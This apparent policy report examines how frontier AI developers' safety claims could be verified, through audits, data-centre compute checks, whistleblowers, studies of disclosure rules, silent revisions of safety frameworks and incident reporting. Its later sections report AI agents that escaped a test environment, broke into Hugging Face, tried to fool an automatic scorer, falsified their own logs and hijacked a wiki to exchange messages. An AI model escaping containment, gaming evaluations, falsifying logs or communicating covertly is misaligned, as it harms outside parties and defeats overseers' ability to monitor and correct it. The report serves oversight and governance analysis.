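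Access to a model's internal workings could eventually make more claims checkable. One tool for this is the linear probe, a simple statistical method for finding patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten out of eleven flags would be false alarms. An auditor could use the flags to decide which responses to examine, but could not use them to prove that a model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose adding them to the voluntary arrangements under which outside evaluators already test models before release, though those evaluators would need much deeper access than they usually get.

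### Comparing reports with data-centre records

Reports of training compute are easier to check because training uses a lot of physical equipment, often in a data centre that another company owns. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning outsiders can find it, deny people access to it and measure it.

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold in the American state laws. The data centre's records show that the developer used 30,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total was slightly over the threshold of 10²⁶. This discrepancy gives the regulator a reason to ask for the training logs, but it does not prove that the developer lied, because some of the chips may have been serving customers.

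Checking a developer's reports against data centre records works less well when the developer owns the data centres, because it then controls both sets of records. A regulator would need other sources, such as electricity bills and chip sales. Records from a single country also miss training elsewhere, so some proposals would have compute providers report across borders. Even perfect records of how much computing a developer did would not show whether it tested the resulting model properly.

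Nuclear arms control offers a model for comparing several sources without giving inspectors access to everything. Under the START I treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged data about their nuclear forces, watched each other by satellite and sent inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. They could ignore anything smaller. A data-centre inspector could similarly examine only jobs that use more than a set number of chips, which would protect most customers' privacy. Developers might respond by splitting their training into smaller jobs, so the inspector would also need to add up each customer's chip use across jobs.

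### Who should choose the auditor

An AI audit is only as reliable as the auditor, and existing arrangements lack most of the changes made in Gujarat. Even under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. The companies that signed the White House accord also choose their own auditors.

A state could collect the fees from all large developers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat part of their work. It could choose the auditors from California's planned registry of AI auditors. The scheme would be easy to run because there are so few frontier developers, but impartial auditors would be harder to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first auditor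 tested, because it can change a model substantially in ten days, the typical gap between the original and repeat measurements in Gujarat.

Regulators would not have to repeat every audit. In the earlier example, lying stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded about 13%. A regulator that checks one report in five would need to catch just over two-thirds of the lies in the reports it checks. That is realistic for false claims that a test took place, but not for false claims that a model has no hidden objectives.

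### Penalties for false statements

Higher fines can make up for a low chance of detection, but only to a point. In the same example, if authorities detect one lie in twenty, the fine has to exceed 600, 15 times the cost of adopting the standard. Mitchell found that most courts are reluctant to impose a fine out of proportion to the offence just because few offenders get caught. A prosecutor also needs a statement precise enough to be false, so fines do little to deter vague reports.

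The tanker rules relied much less on fines. A ship without the right papers could not get insurance or trade freely, even before any court was involved. Similarly, insurers, large customers and data centres could refuse to deal with an AI developer that has no current audit certificate. But if every data centre had to refuse, the certificate would in effect be a licence, and states that accepted a reporting regime because it did not require licences might object.

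### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what no outside record shows, such as a test the company skipped or an incident it decided not to report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Insiders also exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. International inspectors then went to Iran and found that it had broken its obligations, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send to the Soviet Union. An AI regulator similarly needs the power to demand documents and question staff after a tip, because otherwise the company can deny the allegation.

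Whistleblowing works best when many people know the truth. Suppose each employee who knows that a report is false has a 2% chance of telling the regulator in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one tells the regulator is about 33%, well above the 13% needed to deter a lie in the earlier example. If only five know, it is about 10%. A company can therefore lower its risk of exposure by telling fewer people, and as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know. Whistleblowers are a valuable supplement to audits, but a regime that depends on them requires individuals to risk their careers to do the regulator's job.

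### Is California's law a first step?

The main complaint about California's SB 53 is that it relies on this kind of luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and says it may reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI cites the state's own expert report on frontier AI, which used the history of tobacco companies to argue that transparency is not enough without independent verification. Seth and Sankarapu also gave SB 53 the worst rating of the seven laws and policies they highlight, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take deeper access than independent evaluators now have.

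Singer and colleagues defend California's SB 53 as a "critical first step". They argue that governments could entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by acting too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating AI and better information about serious incidents.

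ARI also calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency, so it disagrees with the law's defenders less than it seems to. ARI mainly worries that Congress might copy the law and then leave it unchanged for years, whereas California can amend its laws more easily. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement and California is planning independent testing, which partly supports the defenders. But California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and they could do the same again.

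The defence also depends on the quality of the evidence the law produces. If careful companies report their problems and careless ones hide theirs, legislators will learn mostly about the careful ones. California could reduce this risk before it has any auditors by requiring developers to keep their test logs and a copy of each model they report on. A developer writing a report in 2027 would then know that an auditor appointed in 2028 could check it.

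## Evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct

Audits can make reports more accurate, but accurate reports spread a safety standard only if they lead companies to change their conduct. In Gujarat, pollution fell once auditors reported honestly, although plants there had reason to fear the regulator. Studies of disclosure rules for mines, workplaces, restaurants, hospitals and governments found improvements in several cases, no clear benefit in others, and some harm. There is much less research on AI developers, and most of it examines what they write rather than what they do.

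Injuries may fall after a new disclosure rule because they were already falling. Most of the studies therefore compare a group under the rule with a similar group outside it. If injuries fall by 20% at mines under the rule and by 8% at other mines, researchers attribute the extra 12 percentage points to the rule. This is valid only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule, and the sharpest dispute in this research is over that assumption.

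### Publishing information that was already public

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, must now list their mines' safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also announce any imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, within four business days. The government's mine-safety agency had already been publishing the same information on its website since 2000, but under the new law investors could see each company's total violations in its financial reports.

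*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines under this rule with mines whose owners do not file such reports. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. But coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reached the same conclusions.

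The comparison is fairly convincing, because the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for ten years and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered both. Investors also seem to have paid attention. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% when it announced an imminent danger order, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Mutual funds sold some of their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

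The UK made a similar change in 2013, when it began requiring listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Anyone could already look up the verified emissions of individual power stations and factories in a European register. The affected companies then cut the emissions of these plants by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. Companies with many plants in different countries and industries tended to cut less. The rule may not have caused the whole 8%, because British power producers also faced extra charges on their emissions in those years.

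Both cases suggest that where information appears can matter as much as whether it is public. Much of what developers disclose about AI safety is in long technical documents that few investors read. Requiring a one-page conformity report next to the financial results might have some effect even if all of it were already on the developer's website. This would only work for developers that have to report to investors.

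### Publicity as a warning to others

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers with large fines. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions, and OSHA did not make it public. A workplace fined $41,000 was therefore much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA sent the local press a release about it.

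In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one employer affected others. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect weakened with distance but reached up to 50 kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release. An earlier draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

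Johnson (2017) found improvements where labour unions were strong and none where they were weak, which suggests that employers reacted to the publicity because they feared how their workers would respond to it. Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

Frontier developers may be unusually sensitive to this kind of publicity because there are few of them, they watch each other closely, and they compete to hire the same researchers, who can leave an employer they consider reckless. However, OSHA's press releases described violations that government inspectors had found and punished. Their effect is good evidence that naming offenders changes conduct, but much weaker evidence that asking companies to report on themselves does.

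### Repeated reporting by governments

The UN Convention against Torture requires states to report on their own compliance within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. A committee of independent experts questions each government about its report and publishes recommendations, which nobody can force the government to follow.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with a human rights protection score covering torture, killings by the state, disappearances and arbitrary detention. They estimated each state's chance of a review from its wealth, institutions and past record, then weighted the data to make reviewed and unreviewed states more alike, because states are not reviewed at random.

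A review's immediate effect was barely distinguishable from zero, but each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score about 0.235 standard deviations higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the leadership of the army and police. Creamer and Simmons call the improvement modest and suggest that it accumulates because the committee's recommendations become more specific with each review.

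Governments that keep returning for review may be the ones that most want to stop torture, and weighting cannot fully correct for motives that researchers cannot observe. Creamer and Simmons found that a hidden difference of slightly more than 0.1 standard deviations would make their result statistically insignificant by the usual standard, so the result is far from secure. Many states also avoid the process. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members had never filed a first report, and another 37 were overdue on a later one.

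Autocracies often whitewash their reports, but reporting may still help because it gives other people an occasion to contradict the government. The committee typically receives more than five "shadow reports" from human rights groups and other bodies for every official one, and its members draw on them when questioning officials. *The Proof is in the Process*, a later article by Creamer and Simmons, describes three other ways in which reporting can help: officials absorb international norms, governments learn and build capacity, and the law develops. An AI regime could invite shadow reports from researchers, customers and former employees. It would also need a faster schedule, since even a state that always reports on time files its third torture report nine years after joining.

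### Better scores without better results

For years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful disclosure. The county introduced them in January 1998, after a television station had filmed dirty restaurant kitchens with hidden cameras. Inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display it.

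In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' hygiene inspection scores rose by about 5%. Customers also began to respond to the scores, which had previously made no difference to revenue: a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged the last finding. Ho and colleagues extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling as the outbreak faded, while Northern California had no such outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original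 method to other Southern Californian counties, they found the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the statistical model, the benefit disappeared.

In a reply defending their conclusion, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that illness in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene throughout the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness fell everywhere by about the same amount at the same time. They added that the main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single egg ranch, which later began pasteurising its eggs. The outbreak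 is a more convincing explanation for the fall in illness than the grades are.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that restaurants had become cleaner, rather than inspectors more generous. Without that evidence, the higher scores are much harder to interpret. New York City offers some support for grading, since salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). After the Los Angeles case, however, this comparison should be treated with caution because the two regions have different food supplies.

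There is better evidence that customers react to disclosure. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to better ones when the review website Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by another 9%. Jin and Leslie found that scores rose nearly as much in cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards as in those where display was compulsory. Restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory everywhere, or a standard, official grade may have much of the same effect as a mandate because customers become suspicious when a restaurant doesn't display it.

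Disclosure can also do harm. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. Suppose, for example, that a hospital operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. Its expected death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away the 20 sickest patients, the rate falls to 1% without any improvement in its surgery, and the people who most need an operation may not get one. Statisticians can adjust for patients' health, but a surgeon who examines a patient often knows more about the risk than the statistics show.

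Similarly, an AI developer whose reputation depends on its number of reported incidents could stop serving the customers who report the most problems. Phillip Leslie made the same point about health insurers, warning that they might work towards the best grade even if its criteria were not ideal for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### What the successful rules had in common

Disclosure worked best when someone other than the company measured its performance. Government inspectors recorded the violations at mines and workplaces, and accredited verifiers checked the emissions data. The torture reports, which governments write about themselves, had a smaller and less certain effect, which may be due in large part to the outside groups that correct the reports.

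Disclosure also worked better when the published figure was hard to improve without improving the conduct behind it. A power station can lower its measured emissions by burning less coal, but a hospital can lower its death rate without improving its care, by choosing healthier patients. AI safety metrics vary in the same way. A developer can report a low rate of dangerous responses by picking easy tests, but to report that outside evaluators had 20 days with a model, it has to give them that time.

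In these studies, disclosure usually reinforced other pressure. Inspectors could fine or close a mine, OSHA had already fined the employers it named, and large European plants had to hold permits for their emissions. None of the studies tests what happens when a company discloses that it ignores a voluntary standard. The torture convention comes closest because it has no penalties, but it is legally binding. The evidence therefore supports adding disclosure to regulation more strongly than it supports replacing regulation with disclosure.

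Average improvements of around 10% would also be less reassuring in frontier AI than in an industry with thousands of workplaces, where 10% fewer injuries is a clear success. If reporting persuaded one more of 12 developers to test its models for sabotage, adoption would rise by about 8 percentage points, but a developer that still did not test could still cause a disaster. Improvement among the least careful companies therefore matters most. The Gujarat results are encouraging on this point because the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

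### What developers do with their own promises

Research on AI transparency has mostly measured whether developers disclose information, not whether disclosure changes their conduct. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they reveal about their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes an initial improvement followed by a decline across the index's three editions, the latest from 2025. Public scoring has evidently not been enough to produce steady progress. However, the average score can also fall when an index adds harder questions or new companies, even if no company has become more secretive.

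It is harder still to establish whether developers keep their voluntary promises, because developers can change them. A developer that drops its promise to run a test and then skips the test has not broken the promise. Zhu studied such changes in developers' safety frameworks, collecting every public version that Zhu could retrieve from the 12 developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Seven of the 12 had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 of their revisions.

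Zhu counts a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is responsible, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. A switch from "will" to "may" is material, but a change of wording with the same force is not. Zhu then asks what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. There are three possibilities:

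- The change is **announced** if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- It is **partially announced** if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but does not give the direction or substance of the change.
- It is **silent** if the account does not identify it even that far.

Developers published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The share of silent changes is 64% under the strict standard, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 30% under the lenient standard, which counts only changes that were not mentioned.

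| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
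| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes in total. It published no account of any of the revisions, so its readers had even less help than the table suggests other companies' readers had.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that substantially sped up research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared the pace only with "historical rates", which is much harder to test, though the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 changelog items mentioned this change. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also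 dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, the share of weakening changes falls to 48%. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% becomes 70%. Weakening a commitment can be reasonable, since a developer may have learned that a test was useless. But developers were less open about weakening changes. Under the strict standard, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthening ones.

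Some of the weaker promises now depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI announced this change. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond its competitors' models when it decides on a release. As in a stag hunt, one careless company can allow the others to relax their safeguards.

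### How far to trust the figures

The main weakness of *Silent Revision* is that nobody independent of Zhu checked the coding by hand. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round, and Claude models did the repeat coding used to test reliability. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis about the result. Anthropic's models also classified Anthropic's own documents and those of its competitors.

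The coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. When two other Claude models classified changes as announced, partially announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's decisions was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the 64% figure but not the 30% one. On whether an account mentioned the change at all, each model matched Zhu in 94% of a small sample. The 30% figure therefore depends less on who does the coding, but it still involves judgement, since Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced after rechecking them.

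The rates also depend on whether changes are counted by promise or by section. If a company alters five promises in its security section but writes in its changelog only that it has revised its security rules, counting by promise gives five partially announced changes and counting by section gives one. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable figure exists for another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers are worse than banks or airlines at describing policy changes.

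A change's omission from a changelog does not prove that the company meant to hide it. The changelog's writers may have described the themes they had in mind and overlooked individual sentences. A change in a framework also does not prove a change in conduct, because a developer could keep running a test after deleting the promise to run it, or stop running the test while the promise is still in the framework.

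### Have the new laws helped?

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, too early to judge either California's SB 53, which had taken effect a month before, or the EU's rules, whose enforcement began six months later. Zhu's figures allow a first comparison between the three revisions that developers completed before 2026 and the five they completed afterwards. The strict rate was 60% in the earlier group and 67% in the later one. Weakening changes made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the earlier group and 72% in the later one.

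Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect, good or bad. So far, the share of changes that developers were silent about has not fallen, which casts some doubt on the prediction that a duty to justify changes would make developers more open about them. The share of changes that weakened promises has not risen either, although SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less by making it illegal to break their own frameworks.

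The duty to justify changes may be too easy to satisfy. A developer can explain in general terms why it has made its framework more flexible without saying which promises it has changed. The EU Code of Practice is slightly stricter. Signatories must keep a changelog that states how and why the framework has changed, and must send the AI Office each update within five business days. But a line such as "we have revised our security requirements" arguably states how the framework has changed, and a third of the changes in Zhu's study were partially announced in this way.

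### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. This would take little work. OpenAI's changelog would have needed 42 entries instead of 12, and Microsoft's 21 instead of 6. A developer could also publish a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. In a revision Zhu checked in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries left out two of them.

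A redline alone marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safety test, and it may not show clearly whether new wording is stronger or weaker. The best rule would require both a redline and a list that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each material change. Developers should also have to keep old versions online. Anthropic has a separate compliance document with a detailed changelog, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the changelog is complete. Companies in Zhu's collection also replaced nine files with altered text without changing the version number, and two of those alterations were material.

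Conformity reports would reduce the problem, because a developer cannot edit an international standard. If a developer stopped testing for sabotage, its report would have to change from "follows" to "less protective" on that line, even if it had also edited its own framework. Whoever writes the standard could still weaken it, so they should have to list their changes too.

### Testing the effect on AI developers

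Governments will find it hard to measure whether AI reporting works, because nearly all the large developers operate in the same markets and fall under the same laws. Christensen and colleagues could compare mines that were covered by the rule with mines that were not, but there is no similar group of frontier developers that do not have to report.

One solution would be to compare safety measures instead of companies. Suppose 12 developers report on the same 25 measures, giving 300 developer-measure pairs. A regulator could choose half of these pairs at random for detailed checks and publication, and see after a year whether developers had adopted more of the selected measures than of the rest. If they had, the regulator would need to make sure they had not simply moved staff away from the unchecked measures. It would also need a record of each developer's earlier practices, which Illinois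 could begin collecting in 2027, before its yearly audits start.

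## Who sees the reports, and how candid reporting is protected

Reports get much of their influence over developers from being public, but the more strongly outsiders react to bad news, the less developers will want to report it.

This conflict is milder for conformity reports than for incident reports. Incident reports don't answer a fixed list of questions, so omissions are harder to spot. If a model gets round a safeguard and an engineer quietly fixes the safeguard, nobody outside the company knows there was anything to report. Incident counts are also easy to misread, because a developer that looks hard for failures will find more than a careless one. Conformity reports should therefore be public by default, while incident reports need some protection.

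### Aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA then asked pilots to report such mistakes. Many did not want to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who file them, unless they involve an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it waives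 the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported to NASA within ten days and has no other violation on record in the previous five years.

Aviation accidents follow different rules, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens must investigate it through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so investigators do not assign blame or liability, although police and courts can do so separately. Investigators normally keep cockpit recordings and witness statements confidential but publish their findings, if possible within a year. A government that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing, which amounts to an adopt-or-explain rule.

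The nuclear industry gives specialists and the public different information about unusual events at power plants. Regulators send each other detailed accounts through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Access is restricted mainly to regulators and plant operators in the participating countries, though the agencies publish summaries. The public also gets a rating from 0 to 7 for significant events. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7.

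A reporting system for frontier AI could copy most of this, but not NASA's anonymity. Removing a name works when hundreds of thousands of people could have written the report, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so the details of an incident would often identify the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from the versions that competitors and outside experts see, but they accept that readers may guess the names from the tests described. They would let trusted government bodies see the names.

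### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main attack to between 8 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

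Because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, a duty to report the breach would not have brought it to light any sooner, but a duty to report near misses might have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. If staff had needed to explain each of those events to an outside authority, someone might have seen the pattern.

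California officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were being tested at the time. The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside evaluations. The state's reading is debatable, because the law's exception for deception covers only tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so the exception may not apply. Still, while the law is unclear on this point, a cautious company's lawyers have an excuse not to report.

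OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act excludes research prototypes. The agents ran on two models, one that OpenAI has since released and one that was an internal prototype. It would be harder to apply the Act to a breach by a prototype alone.

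The notification did not satisfy the AI Office. It decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and in October it sent both companies formal requests for information. Anthropic's model had entered three outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

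A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange messages, but the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since the Act requires reports "without undue delay", outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied.

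### What the voluntary investigations left open

OpenAI published its own 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. On the same day two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had requested the analysis and given them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. The researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it, whereas many news stories had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents could already produce answers without properly solving the problems, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

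The analysis was narrow, however. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to their statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. The public therefore still does not know when OpenAI's staff first had reason to intervene, a question that an airline could not exclude from an Annex 13 investigation.

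The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks a full investigation needs. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and proposes shorter initial investigations to establish the basic facts. It suggests that companies log all such incidents and investigate only the worst ones in depth.

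### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a policy brief in September 2026 on the gaps the breach had exposed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

1. make developers report near misses as well as incidents;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
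3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would have brought the breach clearly within California's law. OpenAI needed several days after Hugging Face's announcement to trace the attack to itself, a problem that candour cannot solve but that the fourth and fifth recommendations address. If the agents had carried a reliable mark of who was running them, the victim could have alerted OpenAI. Preserved logs would also let investigators reconstruct events after a company has changed or deleted the model.

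The Three Mile Island nuclear accident shows why the seventh is needed. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The regulator and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the event, but neither made sure that operators of similar plants learned from it. Eighteen months later the same sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. GovAI notes that the EU does not require AI developers to routinely share the lessons of their incidents.

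### The case for a narrow definition

The industry's main objection is to mandatory reporting of near misses. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that a broad definition of an incident will bring authorities so many reports that they overlook the important ones. If the definition is vague, it says, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum wants mandatory reporting to depend on specific thresholds, and prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if sharing a concern can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

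The Forum has a working alternative. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information on flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. It says this has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but does not describe them. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and governments are not yet part of the exchange. None of the three categories clearly covers misconduct by a developer's own agents in a test.

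A law can define incidents precisely without requiring that anyone be hurt. The Forum is right that "any unexpected behaviour" would be an unworkable definition, but a law could list a few events that always count, such as an agent leaving its test environment, entering an outside system without permission, disabling monitoring or falsifying its logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also counts near misses as incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A competent office could read ten times as many short reports.

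Some developers may not want a narrow law. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

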